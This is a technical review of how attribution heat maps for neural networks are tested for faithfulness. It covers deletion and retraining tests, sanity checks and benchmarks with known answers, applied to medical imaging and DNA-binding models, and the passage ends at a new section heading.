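A deletion test removes pieces of the input in order of attributed importance, highest first, and records the network's score after each removal. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall early. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) credits Samek and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2016. The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores. For n equal pieces and scores s₀ to sₙ, it is

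area = (1/n) × Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2

Suppose a scan has three pieces, and removing them in the order given by one heat map lowers the model's score from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and their sum divided by 3 gives an area of 0.33. Another map ranks the pieces in reverse order, so the score goes from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.8 and then 0.1, and the area is 0.72. A lower area is better, because the second map's area is larger as a result of leaving the piece that mattered most until last.

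The test can tell apart maps that a radiologist could not. In the hospital marker example, a map that ranks the marker first gets a low area, while a map that ranks the cloudy patch first gets a high area, even if it looks sensible.

An insertion test instead starts from a blank input and restores the highest-ranked pieces first, so a higher area is better. The two tests can rate the same map quite differently. When the two motifs of the previous section are removed in turn, the "either suffices" network scores 1, 1, 0, which gives a deletion area of 0.75. When they are restored, it scores 0, 1, 1, which gives an insertion area of 0.75. For the "both needed" network, both areas are 0.25. No ranking could do better in either case, because the motifs are interchangeable. An area is therefore useful only for comparing maps of the same network, preferably alongside a random order.

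Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a map that gives one piece 98 percent of the credit does as well as a map that gives it 40 percent, provided the ranking is the same. Occlusion also has an advantage because it computes its scores by the same operation that the test repeats.

A more serious problem is that a scan with many pieces removed is unlike anything in the training data. The network's score may fall for that reason, whatever those pieces contained.

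### Removing features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose when its inputs differ from its training data. Their network classified everyday photographs with 76.68 percent accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network had not been trained on such images.

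In ROAR (remove and retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, the researcher computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall a lot. Hooker and colleagues checked this logic on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of them informative. They ranked the 12 useless inputs first, the worst possible ranking. Accuracy still dropped quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until 75 percent of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

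On photographs, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better. One averages the squares of the maps and the other takes their variance.

Later work has raised doubts about these results. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the network that the attribution explains, but they argue that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the missing inputs. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy does not fall. For example, if a faithful map picks out the hospital marker and ROAR blanks the marker on every film, the new network can learn to use the lungs instead. Accuracy may then hardly change, and the faithful map would score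 poorly.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution map can do better under ROAR after losing all its information about the network. In the paper's example, an image has two pixels, each set by a coin flip, and the label always equals the first. Faithful maps would point to the first pixel for some networks and to the second for others. A map that points to the first pixel for every network does better under ROAR, because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

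The same thing happens with ordinary images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed areas seems to explain this. If scattered pixels are missing from a photograph of a bird, the neighbouring pixels still show most of the picture, whereas removing a solid block can take out the whole head. When half of each bird photograph was removed at random, retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered and 28 percent if they formed one rectangle. Methods that naturally produce smooth maps may score higher for the same reason, even if they are no more faithful.

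Cai and colleagues found another distortion, but this one makes attributions look worse than they are. ROAR removes the inputs with the highest scores first, so inputs with large negative scores stay in the image, and these can be very informative. Suppose a network chooses between pneumonia and fluid on the lungs, and starts with a raw score of 0 for each. A cloudy patch adds 0.5 to the raw score for pneumonia and 2 to the raw score for fluid. The probability of pneumonia falls from 0.5 to 0.18, so the patch gets a negative attribution score for pneumonia even though it raised pneumonia's raw score. ROAR therefore leaves the patch in the image, and the retrained network can learn from it.

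Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked inputs instead of removing them. One version retrains only the final layer, to save computing time and stay closer to the original network. Integrated gradients then beat gradient saliency and SmoothGrad on all three of their small image datasets, although it had done worse than random under ROAR. They count this in favour of the new test because theory predicts that integrated gradients should win. This is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. In a larger experiment with a transformer, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking.

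### Filling the holes

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the shapes of the holes left by removing pixels can reveal the correct label. If two hospitals use markers of different shapes, cutting the markers out leaves holes of different shapes, and a retrained network can still tell the hospitals apart. Rong and colleagues trained networks on the outlines of the holes alone. For one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for complete images.

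Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the missing pixels hard to detect. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. The filled image looks enough like a real one that retraining becomes largely unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when a constant value filled the gaps. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

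ROAD also made the rankings of methods more consistent. A method that is good at finding important pixels should usually be good at finding unimportant ones too, so methods should rank similarly whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01; with ROAD's fill, it was 0.61.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, however, reports that ROAD was no more consistent than simple alternatives on a wider range of networks and datasets. Rankings of methods differed greatly between these networks and datasets, though they stayed stable across different stages of the same training run. Blurry maps also still have an advantage under ROAD, as Song and colleagues improved its results by blurring in 78 of 81 comparisons. Cai and colleagues also object that filling the holes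 with anything other than a method's own baseline tests the method on a different comparison from the one it used.

### A breast MRI case

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much the choice of removal matters for a medical network. They used 1,022 MRI samples from the public part of the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025, each showing one breast and labelled no lesion, benign or malignant. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The network was a transformer that processes each slice of the scan and then combines the slices into a prediction.

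They compared seven ways of making heat maps. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use attention weights alone. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of by an average over the whole map.

The test removed patches in steps of 5 percent, using one of four kinds of masking. The scans had been rescaled so that a typical value was near 0. Black masking set a patch to −10 and white masking set it to +10, both outside the range of any test scan. Minimum-intensity masking used the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking needs no replacement value, because it blocks the chosen patches from passing information to the rest of the transformer. The table gives the deletion areas for the explanation methods that make a separate map for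 each class.

| Method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

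(The paper gives two different figures for GMAR under attention masking.)

With black masking, the best method, gradient attention rollout, barely beat a random order, scoring 0.346 against 0.355 (lower is better), and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was much wider, at 0.336 against 0.512. Nearly all of the change came from the random order's score, because black patches were so unlike the network's usual inputs that its confidence fell sharply wherever they were placed. Someone who used only black masking might have concluded that none of these heat maps was useful.

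Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it avoids strange pixel values, but a scan with most of its patches missing is still unlike the training data.

Even with attention masking, the best method depended on the measure. Grad-CAM had the best insertion area, 0.637 against 0.505 for a random order, while gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead on deletion when only the first 30 percent of patches counted. HiResCAM is meant to be more faithful than Grad-CAM but did clearly worse on deletion. Grad-CAM's map of a malignant case was more diffuse than the others. Song and colleagues found that blurring improves removal scores, so smoothness may account for part of Grad-CAM's lead, though the study did not test this.

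An attention map is class-agnostic, so it is the same whether it is used to explain "malignant" or "benign". Grad-CAM makes a different map for each class. A deletion test tracks the confidence in one class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below that of a random order. Gradient attention rollout's rose to 0.409, about level with last-layer attention at 0.407. Much of the gradient methods' apparent superiority had come from using class-specific maps. Averaging may also have damaged the maps, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that it is the best way to make them class-agnostic.

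The network was a moderate classifier, with 57 percent accuracy. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) averaged 0.73 over the classes and reached 0.81 for malignant cases. This does not invalidate the tests, because a faithful map should show what a network computes even when the answer is wrong. But the ranking comes from one network and 116 test samples, and could easily change with a stronger model.

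### Randomising the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the scan. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising the training data. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

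Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed as the network's layers became random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained network. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

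Passing this test is necessary in the sense that a method whose maps never depend on the weights cannot explain what the weights do. Passing is not sufficient, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would explain nothing and still pass, since it would produce a completely different map for every network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this weakness affects the actual measurements. A common measure of the similarity of two maps, A and B, is

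SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a map's average within a small window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second fraction is tiny. The test counts low similarity as a pass, so noisy maps do well, and raw gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy.

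A faithful map may also change little when upper layers are randomised. Suppose the lower layers of a network ignore the plain water around a fish. The upper layers then cannot respond to the water, whether they are trained or random, so its score should be near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also randomised a layer in a network with connections that skip over layers, and found that the class scores still resembled the originals. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test so badly, beat gradient saliency and integrated gradients.

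The task also affects what a comparison of trained and untrained networks can show. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, both networks may respond to the digit, so similar maps are weak evidence against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. They conclude that even when done carefully, the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

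*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) returns to. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random. A map of pure noise should no longer pass this second version, because it is already about as complex as a map can be. Passing either version still doesn't show that the right inputs have high scores.

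### Planted features

Researchers can test whether an explanation method gives high scores to the right inputs by adding a feature to the data and tying it to a label. In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) added small trigger patches to chest radiographs from a COVID-19 dataset, gave those images a chosen label, retrained the network and measured how well several explanation methods located the patches. This takes much less work than asking radiologists to outline disease, and it avoids confusing faithfulness with plausibility. Sun and colleagues also reviewed 55 uses of explanation methods in COVID-19 imaging and found that human experts evaluated the explanations in only eight, mostly by looking at the maps.

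Researchers who plant a patch in the data know the rule that generated the labels, but the network may have learned a different rule. *AttributionLab* showed this with images in which the planted rule used objects both in the centre and at the edge. A trained network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network would leave the centre blank, but a researcher scoring the map against the planted rule would count the blank centre as an error.

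If removing the patch and rerunning the network changes the prediction back to the original label, the network depended on something in the patch. This might have been only a corner or a sharp border, so the whole patch is an imprecise standard for judging explanations. The same caution applies to motifs planted in artificial DNA.

### Networks with a known answer

The remaining option is to control the network itself. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, placed four photographs in a grid and cut the network's connections so that each classification depended on just one of them. Any credit given to the other three is therefore certainly wrong. They used the same class in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class. Grad-CAM made this mistake when it highlighted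 a butterfly in a disconnected corner. It averages the gradients over the whole grid and applies the result everywhere, so a pattern that counts in one corner is also highlighted in the other.

Rao and colleagues also found that some methods looked better only because they explained less of the network. Grad-CAM usually computes attributions at the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients computes them at the input pixels. When the researchers compared methods at the same layer, some of the differences nearly disappeared. Rao and colleagues' design keeps the trained weights, so it is fairly realistic, but it cannot show which pixels mattered within the connected photograph.

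*AttributionLab* goes further and sets every weight by hand. The main network has 17 layers and has to name the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. One part detects each colour. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, it computes

C = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is 1 if that value matches the target colour exactly and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only when all three match. The next part counts the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch counts equally, and pixels of a rival colour count against the answer, so the true attribution is known down to its signs.

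Several familiar methods did well only under certain conditions. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when their baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with the usual black, (0, 0, 0), which the eye can barely distinguish from it. LIME's result depended on the software used to divide the image into superpixels. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

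The researchers also used this network to check the deletion and insertion tests, since its true attribution is known. They ranked attribution methods by agreement with the true attribution and then by each test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. They then added extra channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate a trained network faced with an unfamiliar image. The correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, which makes the insertion ranking useless in that setting.

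These figures may not apply to medical models, because a network that counts coloured pixels is much simpler than one that reads mammograms. Still, a method that fails on such a simple task should not be trusted on a harder one without good reason. Success is less informative than failure, because a trained network may combine its inputs in ways that the designers never built in.

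## Do attributions find the binding sites in DNA models?

With DNA, researchers can check attributions against known answers, which is seldom possible with medical images. They can write sequences with motifs at chosen positions, or use natural sequences whose known binding sites are listed in databases. In both kinds of test, attribution methods find some motifs reliably and miss others almost completely. When a method misses a motif, it is often unclear whether the explanation is wrong or the network never used that motif.

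### Planted motifs

In the simplest benchmark, researchers insert a motif at random places in random DNA, train a network to recognise the altered sequences, and check whether the highest attribution scores fall on the motif. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) object in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* that such data lack the complexity of the genome. In cells, transcription factors often bind together, and the motifs of activating factors tend to lie near the middle of a regulatory region, but a network trained on one planted motif doesn't need to learn either pattern.

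Prakash and colleagues therefore built their simulation from real DNA. Their positive sequences were 400-base regions accessible in one of five human cell lines, and the negatives were regions accessible only in other cells. Software found the motifs common in the positives and recorded their positions in both sets. They then shuffled the DNA, which scrambled any motifs the software had missed, and put the recorded motifs back in their original places. They used shuffled positive sequences as the background for the negatives too, so a network could not separate the two sets by their proportions of G and C. Because the negatives also contain motifs, the network has to learn which combinations and positions matter.

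One study tested 19 variants of six attribution methods on how well their scores separated motif bases from other bases. DeepLIFT generally did best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. A method based on Grad-CAM did poorly, although it had done well on an earlier, simpler benchmark.

In that earlier benchmark, the positive sequences contained the motif of a factor called TAL1, whose core is only six bases long (CAGATG), so a single pattern detector in the network's first layer could probably recognise the whole core. Grad-CAM gives each detector one weight for the entire sequence, which works if a match is equally important wherever it occurs. In the realistic data, a match near the centre and beside a partner motif may matter far more than the same match at the edge, but Grad-CAM gives both the same weight. When Prakash and colleagues kept the same layer but used a separate gradient for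 each position, the results were much better for the network with short, eight-base detectors.

The choice of baseline also mattered. For DeepLIFT, averaging over several shuffled copies of the sequence consistently beat a baseline of zeros or average base frequencies, with little gain beyond 20 copies. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, the simpler method it was meant to improve on. This is probably because its straight line from baseline to sequence passes through inputs such as "half A, half C", which the network never saw in training. Prakash and colleagues found that the network's raw score could move further from its final value along this line.

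They suggest two reasons why in silico mutagenesis ranked below DeepLIFT. Changing one base may not disrupt a motif enough to alter the prediction. Alternatively, some of the planted motifs may not have mattered in their context, in which case the low scores from in silico mutagenesis were correct and should not have been penalised in the benchmark.

### Noise in the gradients

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, identified a source of error that comes from encoding each base in four channels. Suppose a network multiplies the channels at one position by these weights and adds the result to its score:

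A: 1.0, C: 0.6, G: 0.7, T: 0.5

Suppose we now subtract 0.7 from all four weights and add 0.7 to the network's constant term. Every real sequence has exactly one base at that position, so no prediction changes. But the gradients become 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.2. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so the amount that the four gradients share is arbitrary.

The correction removes that shared amount. The channels of any real base add up to 1, which confines the data to a flat surface in four-dimensional space. The direction perpendicular to that surface is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). The part of the gradient G that points along n is (G · n)n. Since G · n is half the sum of the four gradients, multiplying by n again gives a quarter of the sum, or their mean, in every channel. Subtracting it leaves

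corrected G_b = G_b − μ, where μ = (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) / 4

In the first version of the network, μ is 0.7, so the correction lowers the score of an A at this position from 1.0 to 0.3. The estimated effect of changing A to C stays at −0.4 because the mean cancels out. The correction changes maps that plot the gradient of the base present, but not estimates of how a mutation would change the prediction.

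The angle α between the gradient and the surface shows how much of the gradient is arbitrary:

sin α = |G · n| / ‖G‖ = 1.4 / 1.45

This gives an angle of about 75 degrees, so most of the raw gradient at this position is noise.

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the effect on 20,000 synthetic sequences, each 200 bases long. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a pool of ten, which covered five transcription factors in both orientations. Negative sequences contained motifs from a much larger pool. They trained each of four network designs 50 times from different random starting weights. Angles exceeded 30 degrees at about 20 to 40 percent of positions and 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 percent. The correction consistently brought gradient saliency, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad closer to the planted motifs. Large angles were also common in networks trained on real binding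 data.

In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it only runs the network on real sequences. Gradient maps still contain other noise after the correction, and Majdandzic and colleagues warn that their method is no "magic bullet".

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022), found that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its maps. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues examined 327 networks that had all done very well on the same synthetic task. The ratio between the average score on planted motifs and the ten highest scores elsewhere in the sequence varied greatly and did not correlate with accuracy. The researchers suggest that some networks learn a needlessly complicated function that still predicts well. If so, a speckled map might accurately show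 what the network learned, and checking maps against planted motifs alone cannot rule that out.

### What genomics papers usually check

Few published explanations have gone through tests like these. Zhou and colleagues searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 that combined genomics, machine learning and interpretability, and found 3,575. They used a language model to extract how the explanations in each paper had been checked. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the model 98 percent of the time.

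The survey found that 86 percent of the papers used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on a person judging whether the output made sense, while 2.81 percent tested it with laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successful examples and typically didn't mention failures, so readers can't tell from those examples how often a method fails. The search terms also covered proteins, gene expression and any abstract with the phrase "attention mechanism", so these percentages describe a much wider field than DNA binding.

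### An audit on five transcription factors

Zhou and colleagues then ran their own audit on three foundation models, which are large networks trained on a great deal of DNA and then adapted to a task. DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3) were each adapted to predict the binding of five transcription factors. They compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which changes each base and measures how the model's predictions of the bases at other positions shift.

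The researchers used UniBind, a database of experimentally supported binding sites, as the biological ground truth. In each sequence, they took the stretch of the same length as the known site that had the highest total attribution, and measured what fraction of the site it covered. The table gives results for NTv3, the most accurate model. The share of sequences with a known site is calculated from the paper's counts and includes unbound sequences.

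| Factor | Why the audit included it | Sequences with a known site | Accuracy | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif; an easy case | 41% | 95.0% | Median above 0.5 |
| MAX | Intended as another easy case | 26% | 88.5% | Median 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 35% | 94.1% | Median 0.2 to 0.4 for most methods |
| SP1 | Binds GC-rich DNA | 11% | 87.2% | Near 0 |
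| TBP | Binds AT-rich DNA | 5% | 85.3% | Near 0 |

An overlap near 0 is roughly what chance would give, because about 90 percent of randomly placed ten-base windows in a 200-base sequence would entirely miss a ten-base site away from the ends. The good result for CTCF also needs a control. The audit centred each bound sequence on the strongest point of the experimental signal, where the motif often lies, so a map that always highlighted the middle might also do fairly well.

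The audit's evidence that methods disagree is weaker than its low correlations suggest. Average rank correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. These correlations cover every position, including the many background bases whose ranking may be mostly noise. The categorical Jacobian also concerns the model's predictions of DNA bases, which are separate from its binding score, so there is no strong reason to expect it to match integrated gradients.

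Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on either list. The best pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, averaged 0.494. Two lists that share 13 of their 20 positions would score 0.48, so this pair agrees reasonably well about where the important bases are, although the researchers describe the score as agreement on fewer than half the positions.

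In the deletion tests, the researchers replaced bases with "N", the symbol for an unknown base. For CTCF, in silico mutagenesis lowered NTv3's prediction fastest. For SP1 and TBP, the deletion area was near 1 with every method, which means the prediction hardly fell.

### Bad explanations or a different rule?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that background base composition distorted the explanations for SP1 and TBP. But the same results could arise if the explanations were faithful and the network relied on composition.

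Their unbound sequences matched the bound ones in length and chromosome, but they don't report matching the proportion of G and C. SP1 binds GC-rich DNA, so a network could classify many sequences by counting bases. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* notes that models of accessible DNA have learned GC content, and its researchers matched the GC content of their negative sequences for that reason. The table also fits this explanation, since only 5 percent of the TBP sequences contained a known site, yet NTv3 classified 85 percent correctly. Unless UniBind is missing many sites, the network probably used something other than the binding site to classify most bound sequences.

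A hypothetical network shows what a faithful explanation would then look like. Suppose its raw score is

z = 0.1 × (number of G and C − number of A and T)

and it ignores N. A 200-base sequence with 130 G or C bases gets z = 6, or a probability of 0.998. Every base changes z by the same amount, 0.1, so a faithful attribution gives all 200 positions scores of equal size. The "most important" stretch is then arbitrary and will usually miss the known site. If masking removes bases in random order, the probability is still about 0.95 when half are gone, and the deletion area is about 0.88. A perfectly faithful explanation would therefore fail both of the audit's tests.

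The masking may also have distorted the results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that the model was trained on the kind of altered input used in the test. Zhou and colleagues do not report training their classifiers on sequences full of Ns, so a high score for a masked sequence may reflect only how the network handles unfamiliar input.

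It would help to know how the network scores a completely masked sequence. A full deletion curve ends at that score and an insertion curve starts from it, regardless of the attribution method. If the score is near 1, even a good ranking is unlikely to do well on deletion. But this may not explain SP1, because its insertion results were also poor, and an insertion curve that starts near 1 should normally have a large area.

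Several experiments could separate these possibilities:

- Scramble only the known site, keeping its base composition, and run the same network again. If the score stays high, the network did not need the site, and a low attribution for it may be correct. If the score collapses, an attribution that ignored the site missed something important.
- Move the site into DNA with a different composition, and put a scrambled site into the original surroundings. *Explainable AI–Guided Virtual Experiments Reveal How DNA Sequence Context Shapes Gene Regulation* uses large-scale swaps of this kind to measure how much a model relies on a motif and how much on its context.
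- Retrain the network with GC-matched negative sequences. *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions* trained models with three levels of GC matching and with shuffled sequences. If the overlap for SP1 rose sharply with closer matching, composition would be a likely cause of the original failure.
- Repeat the deletion test with random or shuffled bases in place of N, and compare each method with a random order.

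Retraining produces a new network, so it tests something slightly different from the other experiments. The swaps test the network that made the original prediction.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides independent evidence that DNA models can rely heavily on composition. It tested DNA language models on 650 sequences, including scrambled controls. The models' apparent sensitivity to regulatory patterns correlated with the proportion of A and T (0.78 to 0.96), and composition had 46 times as much effect as position. These experiments did not test the audit's binding classifiers, but they make it more plausible that those classifiers used composition.

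Base composition can affect binding in cells, so a network that uses it is not necessarily taking a shortcut. *A widespread role of the motif environment in transcription factor binding* found that GC content and other features of the surrounding DNA help distinguish bound from unbound motifs, with SP1 among the clearest cases. *Identification of determinants of differential chromatin accessibility* reports laboratory evidence that both GC content and motifs influence accessibility. An explanation that assigns importance across GC-rich DNA could therefore be faithful to the network and partly right about the biology, even if it scores zero for overlap with the known site.

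### Checking against the model's own behaviour

A network's responses to mutations can provide a better ground truth for faithfulness than a database of binding sites. Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, tested this approach on a network that predicts where cells start translating a gene into protein. They made every single-base change at 200 positions in each of 1,195 sequences, for a total of 717,000 mutations. Of these, 18,682 changed the network's prediction from "start site" to "not a start site". They then checked whether each attribution method's highest score fell on the codon (three-base unit) containing the mutation. For mutations in the short region around the start, they accepted a highest score anywhere in that region.

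Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network layer by layer, did best, at 45.1 percent. Integrated gradients reached 44.3 percent, DeepLIFT 41.9 percent and Kernel SHAP 7.0 percent. The results varied with the kind of mutation. When the mutation created a stop codon, which ends translation early, the best method found it 97.9 percent of the time. For other mutations after the start site, no method exceeded 4 percent.

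These misses may not all be errors. If a sequence is already close to the network's threshold, a mutation with a small effect on the score can change the prediction even though other bases still influence the score more.

### Reporting guidelines

Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines for papers that explain genomic models:

1. Use at least three methods of different kinds and report how well they agree.
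2. Compare the results with random scores and with explanations of shuffled sequences.
3. Choose numerical measures of success before looking at the explanations.
4. Report results for all test sequences, and say how you selected any examples.
5. Test faithfulness by masking important positions, and compare the effect with random masking.
6. Check whether the results hold for uncertain predictions, different base compositions and different kinds of regulatory DNA.
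7. For laboratory tests, sample targets across the full range of scores, register them in advance, include controls and report failures.

They consider the first four mandatory. The fifth and sixth need more computing, and the seventh needs a laboratory.

Most of this is sensible, and following the second guideline would have made the audit easier to interpret. Under the proposed workflow, researchers would also stop if methods strongly disagree, which seems too strict. Rank correlations in the audit were low for every factor, including CTCF, where the maps often found the known site. Methods can disagree because they measure different things, as deletion and Shapley values did in the two-motif example. When methods disagree, it would be better to change the disputed bases and see how the network's output changes.

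### Finding the motifs but missing the rule

An attribution map that highlights every motif may not show how the network combines them. *Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) tested five attribution methods on synthetic DNA with known rules for the order, spacing and combination of motifs. Its Grammar Satisfiability Score measures whether the positive and negative attributions are consistent with the logical rule that generated the data. Methods that located motifs well often scored poorly when the rule required several motifs together or depended on context.

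One reason may be that different rules can produce the same scores, as in the two-motif example. The network may also have learned a different rule from the planted one. Suppose the planted rule requires motifs A and B, but every negative sequence in the training data contains neither. A network can then classify every training sequence correctly by detecting A alone. A map that highlights only A doesn't match the planted rule but is faithful to the network. Running the network on sequences with A, B, both, and neither would show that it relies on A alone.

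*Beyond Motif Localization* also found that structure in the attribution maps persisted as the researchers progressively randomised the network's parameters. Some of that structure may therefore come from the sequence or the network's architecture rather than from a rule the network learned.

Other methods look for the combinations directly. *BaGGLS* (2025) averages the attribution scores over each motif and uses a statistical model to look for interactions between motifs across many sequences. One of its tests uses REST, a factor whose binding pattern has two parts that must appear in a set order and spacing. *Uncovering BioLOGICAL Motifs and Syntax via Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* (Bharti et al.) instead looks for motifs that are sufficient to preserve a prediction and motifs that are necessary for it. In the two-motif example, each motif would be sufficient but unnecessary under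 the first rule, and necessary but insufficient under the second.

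## Do explanations of DNA models match the measured effects of mutations?

Laboratories can directly measure how much a mutation in a binding site matters, which finding the site alone does not show. These measurements provide a biological ground truth for checking attributions. For single regulatory elements, attributions agree moderately well with the measurements. The same kinds of models do much worse on the genomes of individual people, where they often predict that a variant raises a gene's activity when it lowers it.

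### Mutations in the laboratory

A reporter assay tests a regulatory element, which is a stretch of DNA that raises or lowers a gene's activity. Researchers make thousands of copies of the element with different mutations, attach each copy to a reporter gene with an identifying barcode, and put them all into cells. They then count how much RNA the cells make from each barcode, relative to the amount of its DNA. The effect of a mutation is

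effect = log(RNA/DNA for the mutated copy) − log(RNA/DNA for the original)

A saturation mutagenesis assay measures all 900 possible single-base changes in a 300-base element. However, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* that reporter assays lack the complex surroundings a gene has in its own chromosome.

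Other experiments disrupt an element in its normal place in the genome. CRISPR interference guides a repressive protein to an enhancer, an element that can act on a gene from far away, and researchers then check whether the gene's activity falls. The protein silences a whole stretch of DNA, so the method can test an enhancer's total attribution but not the score of each base.

Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, used both kinds of data to test AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts gene expression, DNA accessibility and many other measurements from a million bases of DNA. AlphaGenome matched enhancers to genes about as well as a model trained specifically on CRISPR interference data, but it underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers.

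### Comparing scores with measurements

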